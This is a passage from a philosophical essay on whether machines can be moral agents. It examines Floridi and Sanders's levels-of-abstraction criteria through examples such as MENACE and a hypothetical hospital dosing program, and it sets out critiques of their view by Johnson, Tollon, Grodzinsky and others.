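MENACE has a matchbox for each of the 304 positions the board can be in when it is O's turn, ignoring rotations and reflections. Each box contains coloured beads. Each colour stands for one of the nine squares, and a box has no beads for squares that are already full. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and puts an O in the square for that colour. After X replies, the operator does the same with the box for the new position. O makes at most five moves.

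MENACE learns between games. After a loss, the operator removes the bead picked from each box used. After a draw, the operator returns each of those beads with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. If a box contains four red, four blue and four green beads, the chance of picking red is 4 in 12, or about 33 per cent. If the operator picks red and MENACE loses, the chance of red next time falls to 3 in 11, about 27 per cent. A draw raises it to 5 in 13, about 38 per cent, and a win to 7 in 15, about 47 per cent. Over many games the beads for losing moves run out, and Floridi says that MENACE eventually cannot lose.

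He then describes the machine at three levels. At the level of a single game, an observer sees the board after each move and the final result. MENACE is interactive because it responds to X's moves. Floridi also counts it as autonomous, because nothing the observer sees determines which move it makes. This is generous, since being unpredictable isn't the same as changing without a stimulus, and after its opening move MENACE does nothing until X has played. It doesn't count as adaptable at this level, because the observer can't tell from one game whether it learns.

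At the level of a tournament, an observer sees MENACE play a long series of games and lose less and less often. Ordinary statistics show that its way of choosing moves is changing. At this level, MENACE meets all three criteria and is an agent.

At the lowest level, the observer also sees the boxes, the beads and the written instructions. What looked like a changing rule is now a changing number of beads, which is part of the machine's state and which the operator updates by following a fixed instruction. Floridi concludes that MENACE isn't adaptable at this level and is therefore not an agent, although the matchboxes are the same at every level and only the observer's information about them differs.

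### When the code is visible

Nothing in this result depends on matchboxes. Let *s* be a system's state, *i* its input and *f* its rule, so that its next state is *f*(*s*, *i*). The system is adaptable if the input also replaces *f* with a new rule, *g*(*f*, *i*). Now count the rule as part of the state. The state is then the pair (*s*, *f*), and the next state is the pair

(*f*(*s*, *i*), *g*(*f*, *i*)).

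The larger rule that takes each pair to the next one never changes. In MENACE, *s* is the position on the board, *f* gives the odds for each move, and *g* is the instruction for adding and removing beads. (Because the moves are random, *f* fixes only the odds of the next state, but this makes no difference.) Any system that changes its rules in a regular way is no longer adaptable when viewed at a level that shows how it changes them.

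Floridi seems undecided about this. When he introduces adaptability, he says it may follow from the other two criteria if an agent stores its rules in its internal state, where the observer can see them. MENACE stores its rules this way, but he concludes the opposite about it.

He says the lowest level suited early programs because users could read the code. Companies now hide the code, so he considers the level of the tournament appropriate for modern software, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. But then a company could make its email filter an agent by hiding the code, and reverse this by publishing it. A nurse and an engineer could also give opposite answers about whether the same pump's dosing program is an agent, and both be correct.

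Someone who can read a program's code also may not know what the program will do. The engineers in the hospital case had the code but could not have predicted the overdose. Floridi would probably do better with a criterion based on what best explains a program's behaviour than with one based on what its users are allowed to read.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, contrasted the user's view of a program with the designer's. They imagined a program controlled by a table that might be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. They argued that, from the designer's view, an unmodifiable table distinguishes an artificial agent from a human one, so a program with such a table is not a moral agent and its designer is fully responsible for it. They added that the designer keeps a strong responsibility even for a program with a fully modifiable table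 that can learn, has something like intentions and meets all of Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

Floridi and Sanders could accept the first of these conclusions, because a program that can't modify its table isn't adaptable from the designer's view. The second is about the designer, and the program could still be an agent too, since one person can share responsibility for what another does. Still, Grodzinsky and colleagues were right to ask why the user's view should decide the matter when the designer can see more.

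Floridi partly answers this in the 2013 version. He doubts that a program would be disqualified as a moral agent if, at some level, we could trace everything it does to its designer. Neuroscience might one day describe people in a similar way, and we would then have to conclude that there are no moral agents at all. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a fixed underlying mechanism rules out agency at a higher level. If brains follow the laws of physics, the argument about pairs also applies to Alice, and she stops being adaptable at a low enough level.

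But most people would say that Alice is an agent whether her friends or her neuroscientist describe her, and that the neuroscientist's description leaves this out or puts it in other terms. If the comparison holds, Floridi should say the same about MENACE. Instead, he says that at the lowest level it "fails to be an agent".

### H and W

The criteria so far define only an agent. A further principle, which Floridi labels (O), defines a moral agent. An action is "morally qualifiable" if and only if it could cause something morally good or bad, and an agent is a moral agent if and only if it can perform such an action.

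In the 2013 version, Floridi adds that an action causes good if it decreases entropy in the infosphere and evil if it increases it. With this addition, nearly every agent would be a moral agent, because even an email filter destroys an informational entity when it deletes a message. Yet he writes in the same chapter that many artificial agents are not moral agents. He has also stated the principle without the addition, and that version is better because people who disagree about what is good and evil can all use it.

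To apply the principle, Floridi imagines a hospital security camera that shows everything needed to judge how interactive, autonomous and adaptable things on the ward are. It shows two agents, H and W, attending to a patient. Both record facts about her health, make flexible decisions that change the room's temperature, and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. Then H kills the patient and W cures her, though Floridi doesn't explain how both can happen to the same woman. Each acted on the information it had, could have acted differently and was not simply following orders. By (O), both are moral agents. One is human and the other is artificial, and Floridi asks whether the reader can tell which is which. He says anyone who cannot will agree that the class of moral agents must include artificial ones.

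This does not follow. A kilogram of gold and a kilogram of lead weigh the same on a kitchen scale, but a jeweller shouldn't pay the same for both. To conclude from the scale that they are worth the same, we would have to know that only weight affects the price. Likewise, H and W may look alike on camera only because the camera doesn't record how they differ.

The level is too coarse even for cases that involve only people. A nurse's fatal injection could look the same on film whether or not she meant to kill. A description that can't distinguish a mistake from a murder omits something most people consider morally important. Floridi answers that intention bears on whether an agent is responsible, not on whether it is a moral agent, a distinction he and Sanders defend separately.

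Floridi compares his example to Turing's test, but the comparison weakens his case. Turing's examiner can ask about anything, so a machine without intelligence has many chances to fail. No one asks H and W any questions. If someone asked each of them why it had changed the treatment, and kept asking, the difference might soon appear, or it might not. We would learn more from either result than from the film.

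Floridi also says that the right level must be one at which human beings count as moral agents. This is sensible, but it doesn't favour his level over one that includes intentions, because human beings count as moral agents at both. His remaining reason is a preference for using as little as possible. Here he is inconsistent, because he relies on his own judgement of a particular case but doesn't let his opponent do the same. He rejected the very high level because it made an earthquake an agent, which he thought obviously wrong, without further argument. But when his opponent rejects the camera's level because it makes a machine a moral agent, Floridi replies that the opponent must first show that this result is unacceptable.

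People disagree about whether machines are agents, whereas nobody thinks that earthquakes are, so the opponent's judgement is the less secure of the two. But this disagreement is a reason to leave the question open, and the case of H and W was meant to settle it.

### Ranking the levels

The worry behind these difficulties is that moral agency now depends on how one chooses to look at a thing. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, consider this dependence one of the theory's serious faults. They accept that machines have a moral role but deny that this role makes machines moral agents in the strict sense, and they think the standard account has a firmer basis. One can also object to Floridi's claim that there are "natural" levels at which software is an agent. Perhaps no level is natural, and the one in the hospital example seems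 too simple and contrived to be a natural description of morality.

Researchers have recently had much the same dispute about agency in general, rather than moral agency. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, as does whether it meets each of four conditions for agency. It leaves open how to choose the frame. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a feature of a perspective instead of an objective feature of a system. It sorts systems into three classes by how they process information and holds that genuine agency arises only in the highest class.

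Floridi had answered the charge of relativism in 2008, when the philosopher Bernd Carsten Stahl raised it. He said that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose, that it can be right only for that purpose, and that some levels serve the purpose better than others. A child can treat his father's shoes as ships, and this description works for the game, but it won't help him when he grows up and wants to sail to America.

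The 2013 book adds standards for ranking levels, including informativeness, coherence, elegance, explanatory power and consistency with the data. Floridi also points out that relative facts can be objective. Alice is tall compared with Bob and short compared with a basketball team, but her height is the same in both cases.

This shows that the levels are not all equally good. The comparison with height, though tempting for the same reason, is imperfect. Alice's height and everyone else's are all we need to know about whether she is tall, and they explain why the two answers differ. But even if we knew everything about MENACE at all three levels, and could explain why it looks like an agent from one of them, we would still have to decide whether it is one.

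Floridi could say that a thing is an agent if it qualifies at some level of abstraction. He denies that this would make everything an agent, since he thinks most things qualify at no level. He says nobody has to consider the morals of the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. But his example of SmartPaint makes this doubtful. SmartPaint is a coating whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. An observer who records only the electrical properties finds the paint autonomous but not an agent. If the observer also records the vibrations, Floridi counts the paint as an agent. It is no longer an agent once the observer adds a model of how it works.

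If paint can be an agent to someone who knows just enough about it, a magnetic knife strip probably can too. It responds to a knife, its pull varies with the temperature, and years of knocks weaken its response. An observer who recorded the knives and the pull, but had no thermometer and knew no physics, would see something interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Floridi therefore has to say that a thing is an agent only if it qualifies at a suitable level, and he has to use his ranking to identify the suitable levels.

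One possible limit is to allow only simple descriptions that fit the detailed ones properly. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) does this for causal models, using two sets of mappings to match the values and interventions in a detailed model with those in a simpler one. The paper includes a first theorem on when facts about the detailed model rule out a non-trivial agent in the simpler one. Floridi's method doesn't require such a fit, since any finite, non-empty set of observables counts as a level of abstraction. Adding this requirement would make his theory less permissive and help answer the complaint that agency depends only on the observer.

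His own standards don't clearly favour the levels he needs. A lower level contains all the observables of the higher one and more, so it is at least as informative. Judged by informativeness, the best description of MENACE includes the beads and the instructions, and at that level it isn't an agent. Elegance may favour the tournament level, and so may explanatory power for a player trying to work out why the machine has become so hard to beat.

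Floridi accepts that people must ultimately justify their reason for adopting a level. In the hospital, different people have different reasons. A manager who has to prevent another overdose tonight needs to know which device set the dose and whether it will go on changing its behaviour. The three criteria suit her purposes, and it makes sense for her to call the program an agent. The dead woman's family want to know whether anyone decided to let her die, or could have been expected to care that she might, and the level leaves this out.

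## 2004: Why a mindless agent could be accountable but not responsible

Anyone who watches H and W through the hospital camera and still denies that the machine is a moral agent has to say what the camera doesn't show. Floridi and Sanders expected four objections: an artificial agent has no goals, it has no intentional states, it is not free, and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. They thought only the objection about responsibility was serious, and they answered it by distinguishing accountability from responsibility.

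### Goals, intentions and freedom

Floridi briefly answers the objection about goals. Plenty of software pursues goals, and some of it revises them, so H and W would both still pass if the camera also recorded goal-directed behaviour. He leaves it out because he also wants to study the combined effects of groups and institutions, which he thinks would be unintelligible if agents had to have goals.

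This is right about behaviour. Someone playing against a chess program will do better by assuming that it is trying to win. But the objection is probably about mental states. The dosing program keeps a patient's clotting time within a range, but the hospital chose the range, and nothing is at stake for the program if it misses. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri give the example of a system that screens job applicants or diagnoses patients. They accept that its decisions can have serious moral consequences, but deny that it therefore understands justice or harm, and they complain that Floridi reduces agency to function.

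The objector says that a moral agent must mean or want to act as it does, and must know what it is doing. Floridi calls intentional states "a nice but unnecessary condition", first because requiring them presupposes privileged access to the agent's mind, by a God's-eye view or by introspection, and in practice we can't count on either. He thinks it is better to judge agents by a stated list of observable features than by psychological speculation. If something plays the "moral game", it is a moral agent, and whether it means to play matters only later, when we ask whether it is responsible. His second reason is that consequentialists already think this way. They would still regard human beings as sources of increased or diminished well-being, even under a description that left out all their thoughts and feelings.

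But a condition can matter even when it is difficult to check. Whether a painting is a Vermeer depends on who painted it, even if nobody can now find out. Other people's minds are also less hidden than this argument requires. Juries regularly decide whether a defendant meant to kill, based on what he said, bought and did beforehand. Floridi's own account relies on our being able to make such judgments. He makes the right intentional states a condition of responsibility, so if minds were too hidden for us to tell who is a moral agent, we couldn't tell who is to blame either.

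The appeal to consequentialism is no better. A consequentialist can rank outcomes without mentioning minds, but by that standard a flood is also a source of diminished well-being. Consequentialism is also meant to guide action, which requires agents who can compare their options and choose the better one.

Floridi replies to the objection about freedom by arguing that artificial agents are already free because they are non-deterministic. He wants to avoid the debate about determinism, which he finds endless and pointless. He thinks it is enough that these agents could have acted differently had they chosen differently, and that they could have chosen differently because they are interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive.

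These are two separate ideas, and the first fails. A roulette wheel is unpredictable to everyone at the table, and MENACE picks its moves by a blind draw of beads, but neither is free. The second idea is much stronger, and many philosophers who think that people can be free in a deterministic world have defended something like it. But it depends on what "chosen" means. If the dosing program's choice is just the output of its rule, then the claim is that it would have set a different dose if it had calculated a different one. A pocket calculator would also have displayed a different answer if it had calculated one. If choosing involves weighing reasons, Floridi has to show that the program weighs them, and his three criteria don't establish that. The word "autonomous" hides this difficulty because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, computer scientists generally use it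 for a machine's ability to do complex tasks for long periods without an operator, while moral philosophers use it for acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives.

Floridi answers all such complaints by saying that critics who bring in freedom and intentionality are explaining something obscure by something more obscure, and should propose a better level of abstraction instead. This may well be a fair criticism of appeals to freedom, but it mostly doesn't apply to intention, since people who could never define intention can usually tell whether someone shoved them or stumbled into them.

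### The juridical fallacy

Floridi concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame an artificial agent. "You do not scold your iPhone apps," he writes. But he adds that people developed the vocabulary of responsibility for their own purposes, such as bringing up children, improving one another's behaviour and preparing for an afterlife. He therefore finds it unsurprising that this vocabulary fits only people, and he does not consider that evidence about where good and evil come from.

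He then clarifies the objection, which is that blaming software makes no sense at all, given what software is. He sets aside as irrelevant the cases where blaming an agent would be unfair because it lacked information or had no alternative. On the objector's view, something is a moral agent only if we could, in principle, put it on trial.

The objector sees no point in identifying a moral agent that nobody can praise or blame. Floridi grants that this does not confuse identifying a moral agent with evaluating one, but he argues that it reduces everything we might prescribe in ethics to the question of who is responsible. He calls this reduction a "juridical fallacy". He also thinks the objection changes the subject from what an agent did to what others do to it by judging it, which treats the agent as a patient.

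He counts an agent as accountable for an outcome if it is the source of the outcome and the outcome is morally good or bad. To be responsible as well, the agent needs the right intentional states. Every responsible agent is therefore accountable, but an accountable agent may not be responsible. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be accountable for the deaths, but nobody could blame it unless it had a mental life.

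Floridi supports the distinction with three cases. Good parents tell a small child that what she did was wrong long before she is responsible for anything. A search-and-rescue dog saves a missing person's life, although for the dog the search is only a game. Oedipus does everything he can to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but unknowingly does both. Floridi calls him "a moral agent without responsibility" and considers him tragic because he is still the source of an evil for which he is not to blame.

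These cases show that we can judge what someone did without blaming them for it, but the child, the dog and Oedipus all have minds. The child wanted her brother's toy, the dog wants its reward, and Oedipus meant to strike the stranger at the crossroads. Someone who thinks that moral agency requires beliefs and desires could accept all three as moral agents and still exclude the dosing program. To separate moral agency from having a mind, Floridi needs an example of something mindless that plainly acts well or badly. His only example is the hospital's dosing program, which is the case in dispute.

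Oedipus is also the wrong kind of example. He lacked information, so blaming him would be unfair, and Floridi has already said that such cases are irrelevant. A court could certainly try Oedipus, and it might acquit him. Floridi admits that children may be an exception too, because they will grow into responsible agents, so the dog is the only example left.

An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute examines a similar analogy between a trained service dog and an intelligent machine, which the philosopher John Sullins had discussed. It argues that the analogy fails because the dog can take a place in a network of moral responsibility and the machine cannot. One can doubt the comparison without giving dogs any responsibility. The transceivers that help rescuers find skiers under the snow also save lives, but nobody thinks a transceiver does a good deed. The dog seems to be different because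 it is looking for someone. A transceiver that learned from each search how to ignore interference would come closer to meeting Floridi's three criteria, but hardly any closer to doing good in the way the dog does.

Still, the juridical fallacy is a real mistake. People find that nobody was to blame for a death and conclude that there is nothing more to say. Even if everyone in the hospital case had behaved impeccably, the dose would still have been wrong, somebody would have to talk to the family, and it would be important to prevent a repeat. We can say all this without finding a culprit, but also without treating the program as a moral agent. People try to prevent a repeat after a landslide too, for example by moving the village.

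Making accountability a condition of responsibility raises a further problem. Floridi remarks that law and society treat parents as responsible for what their children do. If only the child is the source of the action, the parents are responsible for something they are not the source of. If careless supervision makes them a source too, the hospital that connected the program to the pump is also a source of the overdose, and the program is only one part of the answer.

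### A threshold for good and evil

If nobody can blame a machine, there has to be some other way to say that it is bad. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* proposes a threshold. One starts with the observables at the chosen level of abstraction. A threshold function takes their values and returns another value, and people agree in advance on a limit for it, called the tolerance. Write *x* for the values of the observables at a given moment, *f* for the function and *T* for the tolerance. The agent is morally good at that level if

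*f*(*x*) ≤ *T*

at every moment.

For the imaginary hospital thermostat, the function is the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being desired for them. Floridi also gives MENACE a threshold by supposing that a company has hidden something like it inside a computer game. Here the function is the number of games it needs before it never loses again. If it still loses after its allotted learning period, it is behaving unethically, because customers will find it too easy to beat and the product may fail.

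An email filter is a better example. Because the filter keeps learning, Floridi thinks it more realistic to judge it by the percentage of messages it misfiles than to call its action bad each time it misfiles one. To use invented figures, if a filter misfiles 12 of 1,000 messages and people have agreed on a tolerance of 2 per cent, the function returns 1.2 per cent, so the filter is morally good.

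Suppose one of the 12 messages came from a clinic, telling a woman that her blood test was alarming and that she should come in the same day. The filter put it in the junk folder. The function still returns 1.2 per cent, so the filter is still morally good.

One could change the function so that an urgent message counts as much as *w* ordinary ones. The filter's score is then (11 + *w*) ÷ 1,000, which stays within the tolerance if *w* is 9 or less and exceeds it if *w* is 10. The mathematics doesn't determine whether missing the clinic's message is as bad as losing nine newsletters or nine thousand. Somebody also has to make urgency one of the observables, or no function can take account of it. People therefore make the moral judgement before anyone calculates a score.

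Floridi acknowledges that human beings set the tolerance by ethical judgement, much as they supply the ranking of better and worse states that Floridi and Sanders used in *Artificial Evil* to define good and evil actions. But choosing the function takes just as much judgement. Kant's remark about the physician and the poisoner applies here. If a poisoner decides what level of a drug is desirable in a patient's blood, a pump that reaches this level every time will never exceed its tolerance. We can call the pump evil only if we reject the poisoner's target, and we need a moral theory to reject it.

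In the abstract of *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, an agent is evil if "some action violates" the threshold, so a single violation is enough. This rule is strange when the threshold is a percentage. A filter that misfiles its first message has an error rate of 100 per cent at that point, so it is evil however well it does afterwards. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, any mistake before its fiftieth message makes it evil. A learning period like the one for MENACE would solve this problem.

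The rule is even stranger when applied to people. A nurse who gives thousands of correct injections and one careless one has done something bad, but few would call her evil. Floridi doubts that mathematics can capture everything relevant about human beings, and he expects thresholds for them to be only partly quantifiable and to depend on consensus. Later in the book he writes that such assessments need practical wisdom, "not a pocket calculator". That is sensible, but it means judging H by wisdom and W by formula, when the hospital example was meant to show that we couldn't tell them apart.

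### Codes and sanctions

Floridi suggests that a professional code could serve as a specification for artificial agents. His example is the code that the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, adopted in 1992. He thinks its eight general rules, which include avoiding harm, being honest and respecting privacy, all make sense for artificial agents. He doubts only one of the eight more specific rules, which is about improving public understanding of computing, and he isn't sure it is reasonable to expect that of human engineers either. He compares the idea to chess, where one rating system covers human and artificial players.

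This is good engineering advice. "Honor confidentiality" could become a requirement that the dosing program never send a record outside the ward. But that specification is for whoever builds the machine, while a code of ethics is for an engineer who has to work out what it requires of her in situations its authors never imagined. The comparison with chess helps less than it seems to, because a chess rating depends only on results. Honesty depends on more than results, since someone who says something false by mistake hasn't lied.

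For artificial agents that cause evil, Floridi proposes three sanctions, modelled on what societies do to people:

| For people | For artificial agents |
|---|---|
| Mild social censure | Monitoring and modification |
| Isolation | Removal to a disconnected part of the infosphere |
| Capital punishment | Deletion without backup |

He notes that antivirus programs already do much the same when they report, repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. He wonders whether it is time to set up agencies to police artificial agents, and asks whether a sanction should apply to one copy of a program or to all of them. If every copy will behave identically, any reason for deleting one is a reason for deleting the rest, but copies of a program that learns may come to behave differently.

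The hospital would have to answer that last question. If other wards use the same dosing program, someone has to inspect every copy, because each has revised its rules based on different patients. Disconnecting the copy that killed the woman would be sensible, but the hospital would need to preserve it or a backup so that investigators can find out how it came to raise the dose.

In deciding what to do with the program, people consider only what will prevent another death. Nobody asks whether deletion would be too harsh or whether the program deserves a second chance. When people censure a colleague, they also want her to understand that she did wrong. Floridi describes the mildest sanction as "maintenance", and the word fits the other two as well.

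### The claimed benefits

Floridi argues that widening the class of moral agents would let us stop judging every agent by human standards and act against evil even when nobody is responsible for it. It would also free developers from a limiting view of what they may build. We would be less tempted to insist on blaming a human being, and could end the regress of looking for a responsible individual. He gives good reasons why that search so often fails: teams write software and reuse components of uncertain origin, other people maintain it for years, programs interact in ways nobody foresaw, and some programs write other programs.

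After the overdose, whichever nurse was on duty could easily become a scapegoat. Evidence of what she knew and could have done would protect her, whatever we called the program. Ending the search at the machine is also risky. If the people who investigated the Therac-25 radiation accidents had stopped once they identified the machine as the source, they might have corrected its software and overlooked the poor response to earlier accident reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this worry among Floridi and Sanders's critics. Calling the machine a moral agent doesn't settle who has to deal with it when it goes wrong, who should make amends, or who must answer for the conditions in which it was allowed to run.

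Floridi can reply that a machine's accountability doesn't cancel anyone's responsibility. He says explicitly that the concept of responsibility is not redundant and that the creators of artificial agents need a better understanding of theirs. This is a fair reply, but it takes back one of the benefits. If the creators may still be responsible, we have to go on looking for them. (Whether there is always someone to find is the problem of responsibility gaps.)

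### Accountability and causation

In ordinary use, to be accountable is to have to answer for something. A manager who is accountable for a budget must explain what happened to the money. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises an argument that no machine can be accountable in this way. According to that argument, a machine asked why it did something could at best give the causal history of its action, whereas taking part in a shared morality requires giving reasons that justify what one did. Floridi's kind of accountability requires only a source and a morally good or bad effect, without anyone having to answer for it, so it seems to be no different from causation.

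Floridi's own comparison strengthens the suspicion. He says that when we re-engineer a harmful program we are not punishing it, any more than people punish a river by building higher banks. He is right that correction differs from punishment. But the people who raise the banks identify the source of an evil and act to prevent it without treating the river as a moral agent, so engineers can do the same with a program.

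Floridi could answer that a program is accountable because it revises its own rules, which makes it an agent as well as a cause. Accountability in this sense is more than causation, and the difference matters in practice. Once the river banks are high enough, the town can stop worrying for a while, but engineers who correct a program that learns have to keep watching it, because it may relearn the same fault.

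Bacteria in a hospital ward provide a test of whether the addition is a moral one. A colony responds to its surroundings, grows and mutates when nobody disturbs it, and becomes resistant to an antibiotic after exposure to it. Doctors have good reason to describe it at this level, because they need to know which drugs will still work. The colony seems to meet all three criteria, and if it kills a patient, it is the source of an evil. Floridi would then have to call it a moral agent, accountable for the death. He might be willing to, but doctors would learn nothing from the label that they didn't already know from calling the infection resistant. It would also be hard to distinguish moral evil from natural evil.

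### Is the dispute only about a word?

Floridi and his critics agree that programs can cause serious harm, that some programs change their own rules, that blaming programs would be absurd, and that people should correct them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers deny that current computers are moral agents in the sense of being morally responsible, and Floridi agrees with them. Much of the argument would disappear if, instead of "moral agent", Floridi said "adaptive source of harm" and his critics said "morally responsible agent".

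Some of the disagreement would remain, because words like "accountable" have consequences. If a hospital's lawyers said that the dosing program was accountable for the woman's death, most people would take this to mean that the hospital was not. Grodzinsky and colleagues hold the designer responsible even for a program that can rewrite itself, and one can accept or reject that view under any definition of a moral agent. If Floridi held that the program's accountability reduces the designer's responsibility, he and his critics would disagree about who owes what to whom. He doesn't say this, although his hope of ending the regress suggests it.

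They might also disagree about whether moral requirements apply to the program itself. Everyone can say that the program should not have raised the dose, but this might mean only that it malfunctioned, as when people say that a clock should have struck twelve. When a doctor should not have raised a dose, there was a reason against it that she could have recognised and acted on. If Floridi thinks that the program was subject to the same kind of requirement as the doctor, he has to explain how such a requirement could apply to something that can't recognise reasons. If he means only that the program malfunctioned, his critics can agree with him and still reserve the word "moral" for requirements like the doctor's.

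His text supports both readings. He insists that moral prescription can apply where nobody is responsible, and gives the example of a parent correcting a child, who can come to see why she shouldn't hit her brother. But for artificial agents he prescribes repair, isolation and deletion, which engineers have to carry out.

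## 2004–2009: The case that moral agency needs intention and consciousness

Suppose John is holding a loaded gun when he has a seizure. His finger jerks, and the gun fires and kills Mary. John meets all three of Floridi and Sanders's criteria, since he responds to his surroundings, changes without a stimulus and learns from experience. Their definition makes him accountable for Mary's death because he is the source of it, but most people would say that John didn't do anything, because the seizure made his finger move.

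Cases like this are the best support for the standard account of moral agency. Floridi thought that intention matters only when we ask whether an agent is responsible for what it did. In the seizure case, intention also matters when we ask whether John did anything at all. Floridi could say that the source of the death was a fault in John's brain and not John himself. But then he needs to distinguish the jerk from a deliberate squeeze of the trigger, and the obvious difference is that John would have meant to squeeze it.

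Between 2004 and 2009, several philosophers argued that computers lack something the standard account requires, but they disagreed about what. Deborah Johnson said it was an intention that comes from freedom, Bernd Carsten Stahl said it was an understanding of what data mean, and Kenneth Himma said it was consciousness.

### Johnson's five conditions

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), set out the standard account as five conditions, which she took from joint work with the philosopher Thomas Powers. Behaviour is an action, and so open to moral judgement, only if it meets all of them:

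1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, one of which is an intending to act. Together these form a reason for acting.
2. There is an outward, bodily event.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on a patient, which the action can harm or help.

All behaviour, including a sneeze, has causes. Johnson holds that only an action can also be explained by the agent's reasons, meaning what the agent believed, wanted and intended.

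Johnson thinks computers can easily meet the last four conditions, and the dosing program in the hospital case does. Changes in its memory made the pump run faster, which put more of the drug into the woman's blood, and the woman was a moral patient. Johnson counts a computer's memory as internal even though it is as physical as the pump, because brain states are physical too and we distinguish inside from outside in roughly the same way for people and computers.

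The first condition is the one computers fail, for two reasons. Johnson denies that they have mental states, and thinks people who say otherwise are speaking metaphorically or stretching the word "mental". She also argues that even if some of a computer's states did count as mental, none would be an intending to act, because an intending to act arises from the agent's freedom.

### John, Jack and free will

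Johnson explains this freedom with the case of John and Jack, who have exactly the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both believe that she is about to do something reprehensible and want her to stop. John picks up a gun, aims and pulls the trigger. Jack also sees a gun at hand, but he never forms the intention to stop her. Johnson connects this difference with their freedom, since John chose to shoot and Jack did not.

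The case is a good reminder that wanting differs from intending. People want many things that they never decide to pursue. The dosing program seems to have no comparable gap, because once its rule returns a higher dose, the pump delivers it. (Engineers could presumably add a stage at which the program holds a plan and reviews it before acting.)

It is much less clear that freedom explains the gap. If John and Jack have the same reasons, then John's reasons can't explain why he shot when Jack didn't, and the difference begins to look like luck. In real life we would look for another difference between them. Perhaps Jack's parents taught him to hate violence, or perhaps he doubted his own judgement. If we found such a difference, we would understand the shooting better and would not think John any less of an agent.

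Randomness wouldn't make a computer free either, since a roulette wheel is random but isn't free. Johnson accepts that some computers may be non-deterministic but denies that this makes them free in the way people are.

However, she can't say what else people have. She calls the non-deterministic side of human action "somewhat mysterious" and writes that we have "no way of knowing" whether a computer's indeterminism is, or ever will be, like ours in the morally relevant way. That is a good reason to suspend judgement, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

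Fabio Tollon, in *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines*, objects that Johnson's argument presupposes libertarianism about free will. Libertarians think people act freely, and that this is possible only because prior causes don't determine everything they do. Many philosophers are instead compatibilists, who think, roughly, that a person acts freely if she acts on her own aims without coercion or manipulation, even if prior causes determined what she would do. Tollon thinks Johnson causes more problems than she solves by bringing this unresolved dispute about humans into a discussion of machines.

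Tollon is right about this, but most of Johnson's first condition survives. A compatibilist can still say that John acted when he meant to shoot Mary and did not act when he had a seizure. For a machine, the compatibilist would ask whether it has aims of its own and can revise them in the light of reasons. Floridi and Sanders reply on freedom that their agents could have chosen differently, but this doesn't answer the question, because they assume that the agents choose. The dosing program would probably fail the compatibilist's test, since it can change the dose but can't consider whether the hospital's target is a good one. But a compatibilist has no reason to think that every future machine would fail.

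### The landmine and the worm

Johnson calls computers moral entities rather than morally neutral ones, because people make them for a purpose and how they make them has moral importance. A designer sets up an artefact to turn certain inputs into certain outputs, as a search engine turns typed words into a list of results, and the artefact stays ready to do so long after the designer has finished. Johnson calls this readiness the artefact's intentionality, but she doesn't mean that the artefact wants anything.

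A user then supplies the input. Johnson therefore sees a triad of designer, artefact and user at work when someone acts with a computer. She thinks we should evaluate all three.

Johnson's simplest example is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle and that kills a child who steps on it many years later. Nobody is operating the mine at the time, and once it registers the child's weight it has to explode. The intentions of its designer and the soldiers still explain why it was there and why it went off, so Johnson rejects the idea that it acts by itself or is a natural hazard like a loose boulder. The designer made a device that explodes under enough pressure from any source, and the soldiers chose the field, although none of them meant to kill this child.

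The contrast with natural objects is convincing. Two pits might have the same shape, though rain washed out one and a hunter dug the other. A child who falls into either may break a leg, but only the hunter's pit exists because somebody wanted something to fall into it. A critic might say that this difference concerns the hunter, so calling the pit a moral entity adds nothing. Johnson's best answer is that the design itself needs examining. A mine that disarmed itself after a year would have spared the child, and investigators who considered only the soldiers' intentions would miss this.

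Johnson then asks whether it matters if the artefact can learn. In her example, a user launches a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a kind of malicious software, in each one it finds. The program reports back to the user and learns the most efficient way into each type of machine. After a while, neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it gets in.

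She thinks this changes nothing, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn". People who build or launch something they don't fully understand are taking a risk, and they should be careful about what they release. She agrees with Grodzinsky and colleagues on the designer's responsibility.

This seems right about the designer and the user, but the example is an easy one because the user wanted to break into computers and the program did that. In the hospital case, nobody wanted the overdose. Still, the triad gives the woman's family sensible questions to ask, such as why the engineers let the program revise its own rules and why the hospital connected it to a pump without requiring a doctor's approval.

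The example doesn't rule out that the program is also an agent, since an officer who orders soldiers to burn a village shares responsibility with the soldiers who obey. To exclude the program, Johnson has to claim that nothing whose learning was programmed can act on its own account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hakli and Mäkelä argued similarly in 2019 that a robot can't have the autonomy required for moral agency because its capacities come from engineering and programming.

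This argument has some force, since we would probably excuse a man whose captors had implanted a desire to kill. But people don't choose their genes or upbringing either. The more likely reason to excuse the man is that the desire bypassed his judgement. If engineers built a machine that could examine what they had taught it and reject some of it, it's hard to see why the origin of this ability should count against the machine.

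Tollon points out that engineers get such systems to work by running them, finding faults, repairing them and running them again, so the systems' apparent independence is partly the engineers' achievement. He uses this to criticise descriptions of machines as "autonomous", including Johnson's, but it fits her triad well.

### Responsibility and ways of speaking

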